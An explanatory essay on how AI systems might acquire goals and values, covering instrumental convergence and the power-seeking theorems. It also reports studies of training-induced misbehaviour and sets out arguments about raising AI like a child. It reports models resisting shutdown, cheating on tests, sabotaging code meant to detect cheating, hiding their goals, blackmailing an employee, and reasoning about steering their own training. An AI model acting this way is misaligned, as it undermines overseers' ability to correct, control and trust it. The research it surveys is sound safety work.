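The agents that copied a teammate's cheat learned from an example, but some philosophers and AI researchers expect capable systems to acquire certain aims without one, because those aims help with almost any goal. If they are right, a system might come to seek power and survival even if developers removed every mention of them from its training text.

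### Why a chess robot might want money

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). His later article *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It could use money to buy chess books and tutors, and its goal gives it no reason not to rob a bank to get that money.

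The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system has a final goal that concerns the future, and it chooses actions that serve that goal.
2. For most such goals, in most situations, the system is more likely to succeed if it survives, gains resources and keeps the same goal.
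3. The system is intelligent enough to work this out.
4. So it will tend to pursue survival, resources and an unchanged goal, unless it has a stronger reason not to.

The tendencies Omohundro called "drives" are different from an animal's innate drives. Bostrom points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although most people have good reasons to do it. A rat feels hungry whether or not eating serves another goal, whereas the chess robot would have no reason to stay plugged in if it could win just as many games without power.

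Bostrom also describes exceptions to the second step. An agent may do better with less intelligence if thinking uses too many resources. A sea squirt larva, for instance, swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its own brain. An agent might even change its final goal if others will only make a deal with an agent that truly values keeping its word. But a system with a modest goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, could still go on acquiring resources to recheck the count if no other action is worth more to it.

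### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. (This is the same Alex Turner who later worked on shard theory.) A small decision tree shows the idea. A robot in a corridor can press its own off switch or go through a door to one of three rooms, where it will stay:

```
Corridor
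├── press the switch ──── off
└── go through the door
    ├── library
    ├── workshop
    └── garden
```

Suppose the robot's goal gives the four endings scores of 10, 6, 3 and 1, but we don't know which ending gets which score. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. Being off gets the 10 in six of these, so a robot that always chooses the highest-scoring ending presses the switch in 25% of cases and goes through the door in 75%.

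Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping scores. If a goal makes "off" the best ending, exchanging the scores of "off" and "library" gives a new goal that makes it best to go through the door. Every goal that makes the switch the best choice therefore has a partner that makes the door the best choice, so the first kind can never be in the majority. The proof works for any set of scores because it depends only on the shape of the tree.

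Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a position as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each ending gets a random score between 0 and 1, the best available score averages 1/2 when there is one ending and 3/4 when there are three. Going through the door therefore counts as seeking power, even though it gives the robot no control over anyone. They suspected that agents of this kind would also gather resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it.

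The theorems are about agents that always make the best choice for their goal, in a simple world they can observe completely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many kinds of agent that choose less well. The extension depends on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect its choice to other options.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the percentages depend heavily on how we count endings. Suppose engineers replace the robot's off state with ten harmless dreams, each about counting sheep in a different field. Ten of the 13 endings now follow from being switched off, so by the same reasoning 77% of goals would favour falling asleep. Accepting that figure would mean that developers have an easy way to make robots harmless. If we reject it because a robot would probably care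 no more about ten such dreams than about one, we shouldn't trust the original 75% either.

Thorstad's example undermines the counting argument but not Omohundro's. The chess robot has a reason to avoid both the dreams and being switched off, since it can't play chess in either state. But we can predict what it will do only if we know that it wants to play chess.

### Trained systems do not have random goals

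Developers train a system on tasks they have chosen, so its goal is not random and may be one that power would do little to advance. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to answer this objection by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's experience equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

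Training similarly leaves open how a goal scores any situation that the agent has never met. Krakovna and Kramar can therefore swap the scores of unfamiliar endings and still have a goal that fits the training. If an agent in a new situation can either shut down or reach any of *n* states that it can keep returning to, the share of fitting goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least:

n / (n + 1)

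With three such states the share is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the strong assumptions this proof requires. The agent must care about the future almost as much as the present, and the new situation must not lead back to anything the agent met in training. They also assume that training picks at random among all the goals that fit the training data. But real networks have inductive biases, and we don't know whether those biases favour goals that make a system avoid shutdown.

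Training may also push a system towards power. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), seeking power often leads to useful results, so developers who reward the results may reward power-seeking too. If they punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach the system to hide it. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which language models played games, and those that researchers had trained to maximise their score took the most power-seeking actions.

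Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might likewise pass up power that would harm people. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and said that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

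That answer shows that GPT-4o had learned the moral objection, but not that the model would act on it. Vaid's agents often cheated despite clear instructions not to. Still, Thorstad is right that the argument needs a claim about how strongly a system wants power relative to its other aims, and neither Bostrom's argument nor the theorems supply one.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that power is useful for most goals in a fairly general setting, but also that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, whether a large budget or access to secret files gives an agent more power can depend on whether it wants to build things or know things. We can predict more from the argument when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would be well placed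 to achieve any goal.

### Preferences that become more consistent

A system needs fairly stable goals before it can pursue anything as a means to them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) looked for such goals by giving language models choices between outcomes in many scenarios, then checking whether scoring the outcomes on a single scale could explain each model's choices.

A model's preferences can't be ranked on a single scale if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would form a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices became more consistent as the models became more capable. Developers had not written these preference scales into the models.

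The consistency of models' answers could easily come from human text. Nearly everyone would rather save ten lives than one, and would rather save one life than a pencil, and a model that has learned more from human writing should reproduce that order more reliably. Post-training also makes a model play one character most of the time, which should make its answers more consistent. Neither explanation requires a model to have inferred that something would be useful to it.

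Critics also doubt that the preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express can change a good deal with the format of a question. A preference that disappears when someone rewords the question is not a value, even if it fits a scale well. A forced choice between two outcomes also gives a model no way to express indifference.

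### From cheating to sabotage

An AI system's misbehaviour can spread beyond what its training rewarded. The best-known example is an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats earned a reward. Models that cheated on the coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere.

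The model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them while appearing well behaved. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks as an agent.

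The reward explains the cheating but not the sabotage, which had never brought the model any reward. One possible explanation is instrumental convergence, since a system that gets reward by cheating has a reason to weaken whatever might catch it. The other is that the model may have learned from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct.

Giving the model permission to cheat during training reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated. Both explanations predict less sabotage, because a model with permission to cheat has no reason to hide its cheating. But the explanation from human text better accounts for why the model trained without permission also became willing to cooperate with malicious people, since that would not help it pass a programming test.

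In a related experiment, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of exploiting the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing poems. The trained model wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown could be a means to better scores, but becoming a dictator is an unlikely means to them and is much more typical of a villain in fiction.

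Researchers are starting to measure how traits spread during training instead of guessing from the result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to calculate which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, a trait spreads because answers that show it earn more reward than others. If sabotage became more common without earning more reward, there would have to be another cause. For example, rewarding cheating could strengthen weights that the model also uses for sabotage.

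### When a system reasons about its own training

Bostrom's argument implies that an intelligent system would try to keep training from changing its goals. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported reasoning of the kind such a system would need. While reading records of standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. For example, it sometimes reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely in future.

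A system could influence its training this way because reinforcement learning makes the system's own answers more likely when they are rewarded, and cannot directly reinforce an answer the system never gives. A system that wanted to stay honest could avoid telling lies during training, even those that would be rewarded. The same method could protect bad goals if a system behaved well until training ended. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model seemed to think its developers shared the goals it was protecting.

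This reasoning could have come from any of the three sources. Keeping its goals unchanged helps a system achieve most goals, so a system might work out the idea itself. GLM-5.3 may also have read about it, since researchers have published a good deal on models that deceive their trainers. Højmark and Newman think the reasoning most likely came from the model's attempts to get more reward. OpenAI similarly observed that a model reasoned elaborately about tests and training by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Researchers could test whether the reasoning comes from text by removing everything about AI training from a model's pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI in general, and then repeating the reinforcement learning.

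People also act on predictions about how they will change. Someone who has given up drinking may avoid old friends because an evening with them would revive the wish to drink. Others choose to let their values change. Bostrom gives the example of people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. An AI system could likewise have the goal of becoming more compassionate, and would then have a reason to welcome training that made it so.

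When a person changes friends, and when GLM-5.3 is trained, the learner's existing values affect the experience that shapes its later values, much as in gene–environment correlation. Their influence is limited, because the person can't control what the friends will do and GLM-5.3 did not choose its tasks or rewards. If a system starts to choose its actions for their effect on training, researchers who find that its values depend on its experience will also have to ask how much of that experience it chose.

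### Does the structure of a task count as environment?

Simple games provide the clearest cases of an aim that comes from a task alone. An agent can learn Pac-Man by trial and error, without any human text, and will learn to avoid the ghosts because a dead player scores no more points. Turner and colleagues note that staying alive in such games is useful even to an agent rewarded only for satisfying its curiosity. These agents can learn to preserve themselves without being shown an example, though they have to experience dying, and the behaviour they learn is suited to one game.

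The structure of an AI system's tasks is part of its environment, because the tasks are part of its experience. If a system gets an aim from that structure, this is compatible with claim (a), that learners start without values. But the structure is an unusual part of the environment because developers can't vary it freely. They can choose which tasks to set, but they can't make it possible for a machine to finish a job while it is switched off. Gravity is similarly fixed in the environment of every child on Earth, however the child is raised.

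If nearly every task makes survival useful, the tasks' influence will not show up as a difference between systems. Researchers who compared only systems with different training text could then wrongly conclude that text was the sole source of the systems' aims. The same fact would limit claim (c), that a change of environment can produce almost any values. Better text could remove an aim a model learned from stories about dangerous machines, but to remove one that came from the tasks, developers would have to change what the tasks reward, for example by giving full credit to a system that stops when told to.

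## Would an AI raised like a child acquire human values?

If an AI system's aims depend partly on its tasks and rewards, developers might hope to give it good aims as parents do, through affection, example and firm rules. People have proposed educating machines like children since the early days of computing. For this to work for values, a machine would have to respond to a good upbringing as a child does.

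### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so 60 people working at his speed would need some 50 years:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

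To save labour, Turing suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". This resembles Locke's white paper, though Turing thought the machine's initial design mattered. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

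Turing's machine would also be trained with rewards and punishments. A reward would make it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. But he noticed that learning from rewards and punishments alone is slow. A pupil who could learn a poem only by guessing each word, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine would therefore need "unemotional" channels too, such as language. Pretraining is rather like one of these channels. Finding out which of 50,000 tokens comes next can give a network up to log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits of information, while a yes-or-no reward gives it 1 bit at most.

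Turing wanted the machine to think and did not discuss how to make it kind. He also expected its teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". This ignorance matters more for teaching values than for teaching arithmetic, because a teacher can check whether an answer is right without knowing the motive behind it.

Later writers have applied the idea to values. In *Raising AI* (2025), the machine-translation pioneer De Kai calls AI systems "our children". He points out that the systems behind YouTube and Instagram learn by imitating their users, and he wants users to act as role models. But users supply only part of the environment, and the companies choose the training signal. A system rewarded for holding people's attention could learn from even the most considerate users how to keep them scrolling.

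In *Raising an AI Teenager*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson starts from a Ted Chiang story in which people spend years bringing up digital creatures. Stinson suggests that if people raised an AI well, with rich physical and social experience, they might eventually trust it to make its own decisions, as parents do with teenagers. A character in the story says there is no shortcut to the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world. Even if that is true, those years might not affect a machine as they would a child.

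### A lever without its machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a television show in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He finds the lever that controls this power, pulls it off and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks that a parent's kindness is a lever of this sort:

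1. Children respond to kindness by becoming kind because evolution has built machinery into their brains that makes them respond this way.
2. A response that depends on circumstances needs more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs whatever makes the coat, plus a way to sense cold and connect the two.
3. A machine has this machinery only if its developers put it there.
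4. So kindness will not make a machine kind if it lacks the machinery.

On this view, a system that wants only to make paperclips would still want only that, however lovingly it was raised. Yudkowsky adds that it would be easier to build a machine that is kind whatever happens to it than one that becomes kind if its parents are kind. He thinks people overlook the inborn machinery because nearly every child has it, while differences in upbringing are easy to see.

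Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise by saying that nobody could raise a fish as a Mormon. Animal experiments also support it. Gua, a chimpanzee raised by humans, did not learn to speak, and wolf pups raised by humans were less attentive to people than dog pups were.

The second premise is true of fur but not of everything, because a general rule can be shorter than a particular one. As one commenter pointed out, an animal that could multiply any two numbers would probably need less machinery than one that could multiply every pair except 6 and 13. "Do what the people around you do" is a very short rule that produces kind conduct among kind people, while nobody knows how to write kindness as a program. So for a learner that copies, conduct that depends on its surroundings may be easier to build than unconditional kindness.

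In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating a program like a human child would not be enough, but asked whether a "grown" AI would still depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky said it would, but only in the way that its programmers had made the young AI depend on it. His answer means that upbringing cannot replace design, but it leaves open how much upbringing could achieve with a well-designed learner.

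### The debate over nature and nurture

Scott Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), argued that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. By nurture he meant both the training data and the training procedure, and by nature, things such as transistors, gradient descent and the network's architecture. These definitions favour nurture. A child enjoys company largely because of its genes, but if developers reward a network for seeking company, the reward counts as nurture under Viteri's definition.

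Viteri's main argument is that few kinds of mind work well, so competition should make successful minds alike. Networks that recognise images accurately tend to develop the same internal detectors, such as curve detectors. Viteri expects values to converge too, because they are built out of concepts. He imagines octopuses that have invented language models. They would first have needed chip factories and a world economy, which require cooperation on an enormous scale, and he thinks that cooperation would have given them reasonably human values.

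Viteri admits he has not shown that cooperation leads to human values, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also cooperate very well. He also does not expect competition to make AI kind in time. He thinks AI will become smart before it becomes wise, and may one day regret "its teenage years where it killed people". He therefore wants researchers to act as good parents and find training methods that produce kind and wise systems.

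Steven Byrnes replied that he could not tell what "raising" an AI meant without knowing what kind of AI it was. A rock in a loving family would learn nothing, because surroundings become training data only when something turns events into losses or rewards. Children play together because they want to, and that desire comes from their brains.

Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI, not a rock, so Byrnes described a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself day and night for ten years. However loving the family is, the program learns only about chess.

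His other example was a system that watches family life through a camera and learns to predict what comes next. It would say "I'm hungry" when other people would say so, not when it was hungry itself. If someone says these words in 30% of the scenes just before dinner, the system minimizes its average loss by giving them a probability of 30%, whether its battery is full or nearly flat. Even a system with a hunger signal would learn to ignore it, because the signal would not help it predict what other people say.

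A rough norm of reaction for the three learners shows what Byrnes had in mind:

| Learner | Kind home | Cruel home |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Usually grows up kind | More likely to grow up cruel, though many don't |
| Chess program | Learns chess | Learns chess |
| Text predictor | Predicts kind remarks | Predicts cruel remarks |

Viteri replied that a chess program is not what most people mean by AI. He proposed a language model that acts, observes the result and adjusts its weights to predict such observations better. He expected the model to learn to make its surroundings more predictable, and thought that models sharing an environment would benefit from communicating well. Byrnes objected that the easiest way for a system to make its observations predictable is to break its own sensors.

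Viteri eventually agreed that programmers have to put something in. He thought they could keep this to a minimum by designing how the system interacts with its environment instead of listing what is right and wrong. Byrnes was right that a childhood has no definite effect until someone specifies the learner. But once the learner is fixed, its data can still matter a great deal, as Tice and colleagues found when they changed only the text about AI in their networks' training data.

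Even an AI that perfectly copied a human brain might not acquire human values from a human upbringing. Byrnes argued that if developers copied a sociopath's brain and raised the copy in a loving family, they would probably get a sociopath. The twin and adoption studies of personality make this plausible.

### Learning kindness by imitation

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened some of its users and told a journalist that it loved him, although nobody had programmed it to do either. In 2008 Yudkowsky had thought that programmers would have to write any human-like emotional reaction into an AI "line by line", but language models learn to threaten, comfort and apologise by predicting what people write. An untrained network has no machinery for responding to kindness, but it can learn kind conduct from text because its training rewards accurate imitation.

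This does not make a loving home any more useful for teaching an AI values. A network could learn to write kindly from kind people's letters even if everyone who dealt with it was rude, and polite users do not change a model's weights unless developers train it on their conversations.

Researchers disagree about whether imitation gives a model kind motives or only teaches it to act kindly. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that brains become competent through reinforcement learning, while language models do so largely through imitation. He calls their imitation "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When a network learns to predict a liar's next words, it also learns to produce them, whereas a girl who expects her brother to lie does not become a liar as a result. Children do copy other people, but usually because they want something, such as to be like someone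 they admire.

Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, and he credits this mostly to imitation. He fears that later systems will lose this protection because they will learn more as brains do, without imitating human data. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie and steal whenever doing so benefits it, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. The good behaviour of language models is little evidence for or against his prediction, which is about systems that learn differently, though an imaginary optimist in the piece cites both humans and language models as evidence against it.

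His argument could also apply to language models as developers add more reinforcement learning. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) was prompted by the interviewer's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become so capable and was still friendly. It discusses whether post-training adds a "thin layer" of consequentialism, the habit of choosing actions for their results. If that layer grows thicker, imitation of humans may protect people less.

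*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. Most of them describe how part of the system might acquire its own goal and take control, and Cohen and Hutter find each of them implausible. If they are right, a very accurate imitator would be about as safe as the people it imitates, whatever its motives. But this conclusion covers only systems trained to imitate, and the Anthropic models that learned to sabotage safety code did so after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for cheating.

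A model could have values without feeling anything. An imitator that chose kindly in every new situation, even when this hindered its other aims, would have kindness as a lasting priority. So the useful experiments are those where copying a kind person and earning a reward lead to different choices. Vaid's agents often failed such a test by copying a teammate's successful cheating. This does not prove that their honesty was only imitation, because people with real scruples also cheat when everyone around them does.

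### Is human kindness an accident?

Yudkowsky and his fellow researcher Nate Soares take the argument further in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another and could each use their own brain as a model of other brains. An ape could predict a rival's actions by imagining itself in the rival's place. Evolution did not fully separate this imagining from the ape's own feelings, so another's pain came to hurt a little.

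An AI cannot start with this shortcut because it has nothing like a human brain to begin with. It has no toes and feels no pain, so it must learn about stubbed toes as facts about a very different kind of being. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even intelligent aliens might lack general kindness. Aliens that were good at mathematics early in their evolution might have calculated how closely they were related to each individual, and helped a relative who shared 50% of their genes more than one who shared 12.5%. Others might live like ants, whose workers are so closely related to their queen that they don't need general fellow feeling. Such species could cooperate on a large scale without human values, which also weakens Viteri's argument about octopuses.

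They think accidents of culture also shaped human values. For example, belief in a God who made all people equal helped to end slavery, and they doubt that every possible history would have led people to the same moral view. Christians also used the Bible to defend slavery, so religion's influence was mixed. But their main point doesn't depend on this example. They argue that a different species would have reacted differently to each event in human history, and so would have had a different history.

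The story about empathy is plausible, though it is offered as an oversimplified guess. It shows that an AI cannot acquire empathy the way apes may have, but it does not rule out other ways. Apes may have modeled others using the abilities behind their own thoughts and feelings. A language model instead learns to model many people first and then, if the persona selection model is right, uses some of the same abilities to play the assistant. Its representations of itself and of other people may therefore overlap. It is unknown whether this overlap would make the model care about others, since a person winces at someone else's pain because pain already matters to them.

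An AI also does not need to repeat human history to learn from it, because its training text includes the arguments that people eventually found convincing. But the text includes the arguments for slavery too, so something in training still has to favour one side.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a fuller reply. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. He makes three main points:

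- Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns about honesty and helpfulness early in training, so later training is more likely to build its motives from these concepts.
- People who treat strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that AI is alien should also count the many cases in which good behaviour carries over. Models trained with fairly simple methods often behave well on inputs unlike those in their training.
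- A safe AI does not need to want the same future as people do. It needs to reject harmful actions, such as deceiving its developers or seizing power, in the situations that it actually meets. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no human would.

The first point makes human-like motives more likely but doesn't establish them, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand a concept without caring about it. The second is fair, although most of the good behaviour was seen in situations where a model had little to gain by behaving badly. His third point matters most, because it means an AI doesn't have to reproduce human values exactly. It applies best to systems that follow instructions under human control. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in a system that pursued them with enormous power. He also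 thinks that strange motives would be harder to predict, and that relying on them in AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

### Giving a machine social drives first

Developers who wanted more than imitation could try to build in the social drives that an AI lacks. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*, Byrnes proposes that suitable social drives and suitable experience would together produce an AI with good values. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He cites Jilk and colleagues (2017), who also suggested raising an AI in a loving family, but only *after* developers had worked out how human social instincts work and installed them. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work, though he calls this speculation.

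*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) proposes trying to include two drives in an AI. "Sympathy Reward" would make it pleasant for the AI to think that someone it likes is happy. By itself, this drive might lead a powerful system to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. "Approval Reward" would make it pleasant for the AI to think that people it admires think well of it. In humans, this drive also leads to pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes. The proposal leaves out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

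Copying human drives into an AI might still not reproduce their effects. An AI with face and voice detectors like those Byrnes attributes to babies might care about teddy bears or fail to care about some humans. Human honesty may also depend on the risk of being caught, which would be very small for an AI much more powerful than everyone around it. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether pride alone would keep such an AI honest.

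He also doubts that the effects of a good childhood would last. Grown children who move to a distant city often drop habits their parents taught them, and an AI that kept learning might likewise settle into whatever suited its drives and new surroundings. But an AI's early values could matter more than a child's. It may be able to rewrite its own code or take irreversible actions soon after it starts work, so it could make its first priorities permanent before later experience could change them.

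## What does the evidence imply for steering an AI's values?

Developers can't rely on the equivalent of a good childhood to give an AI system good values. They can choose the text it trains on, teach it the reasons for its rules and decide what its training rewards, but each method depends on a claim about learning that may be false.

### Choosing what the system reads

Training text can steer a system's values only if the system takes its priorities from text and then acts on them. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, training text changed the networks' answers, but nobody could check how the networks acted. Developers who use training text this way also have to decide what counts as behaving well.

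In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) describe how seven experts spent about a year turning Islamic ethics, theology and law into training data. The senior scholars among them set out the principles, such as that an answer should acknowledge real disagreements between Islamic scholars and not present a disputed position as settled. The experts tested questions on three language models and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. They then wrote or corrected answers, producing about 2,800 examples in Arabic and English and 5,400 pairs of better and worse answers.

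In a blind test on 150 new questions, experts preferred the model trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgements and a model trained without them in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made a smaller difference (28.0% against 20.9%), which could be due to chance. A few thousand examples can therefore move a model towards a chosen tradition, at least in what it writes. The test did not measure whether the model would still follow that tradition when doing so meant giving up something else.

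Sencar and colleagues did not try to represent the range of opinion among Muslims. Developers could instead train a model to present several reasonable views, or let users choose the values it applies, but someone would still have to decide which views are reasonable and which values users may choose. Adding no data doesn't avoid the problem either. As Sencar and colleagues put it, "alignment does not begin from a blank slate", because pretraining has already influenced the model, so a developer who adds nothing accepts whatever values the pretraining text happened to encourage.

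### Teaching the reasons for the rules

No list of rules can cover every situation, so AI companies also try to teach their models why the rules exist. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude explains the thinking behind much of its guidance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its account of how models should behave around five values, including honesty and human agency, and said it was exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. These efforts rest on the assumption that a model will behave well in more situations if it learns the reasons for the right actions and not only the actions themselves.

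Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using invented scenarios that tempt an AI to do wrong. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 did wrong, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

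| Extra training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About as much data, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 3% |
| 85 million tokens with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most striking, because the user always faced the dilemma in the advice data, yet learning to give good advice made the model behave better when it faced a dilemma itself. This depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

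Anthropic also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. But models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully taken on Claude's character.

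These results do not isolate the effect of reasons. To get answers with more ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model that wrote them to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model trained on these answers might have learned a generally more cautious manner.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared the effects of different reasons more directly in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including being honest, avoiding harm and favouring America. One constitution gave no reasons, and another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from America's interests, so that avoiding harm mattered because it helped the world trust American AI. When the researchers later rewarded the models for breaking the rules, the reasons made little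 difference to how often the models broke them.

This is evidence against the idea that attaching any reason to a rule makes it more secure. But America's lead in AI is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and later training often weakened the preference for America that the other rules were based on. All three models had also learned from examples that reasoned about the rules, so the experiment can't show how much such examples help. It used only one model per constitution. Kutasov and colleagues' results are still good evidence that showing a model how to reason about a hard case helps, but they aren't evidence that every justification does.

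### Changing the rewards and drives

Developers can also steer a system through its training signal. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas their training had not covered, and the gains persisted when testers put the models under pressure. This method depends on the reward strengthening the intended trait rather than something else that earns the same score. The agent in CoinRun, for instance, learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

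Such a reward stops changing the model once training ends, whereas an animal's innate drives keep shaping what it learns throughout its life. Several researchers want to give AI systems similar drives, which would matter most for systems that keep learning after release.

Steven Byrnes proposes giving AI a copy of the drives behind human sympathy and the wish for approval. His proposal depends on these drives having much the same effect in a machine as in a person. Even a perfect copy would be risky, because human social drives have not stopped some people from becoming tyrants, and an advanced AI could have more power than any tyrant has had.

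Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, described a different design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system would predict the results of possible actions and choose those with the lowest cost:

total cost = built-in cost + learned estimate of future built-in cost

The built-in cost serves the same function as pain or hunger. Engineers would write it and training could not change it, so the system could learn new ways to reach its goals while its basic motives stayed the same. LeCun has since suggested empathy and submission to humans as built-in objectives.

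Byrnes replied in 2023 that LeCun had not explained how to write a cost that makes a system care about people. A sensor can detect a low battery, but no simple sensor detects whether a person is flourishing. Engineers would have to write the cost before the system had learned its concept of a person, which is the problem Alex Turner raised about genes and the fear of death. Unlike genes, engineers can search a trained network for the concept and connect the cost to it. But if their detector for the concept makes mistakes, a system that plans to lower its cost will have a reason to exploit those mistakes.

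Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He argued that a mother controlled by her baby is the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He said he did not know how to build such instincts.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is a strong one because a good mother often overrules her child for the child's own sake, and most adults would not want an AI to treat them that way. A mother also usually cares more for her own children than for other people's. Moreover, maternal care may not be a single thing that engineers could install. In mice, some parts of the genome affect only one kind of care, so a machine might similarly become protective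 without becoming patient.

### Training data can do harm without looking harmful

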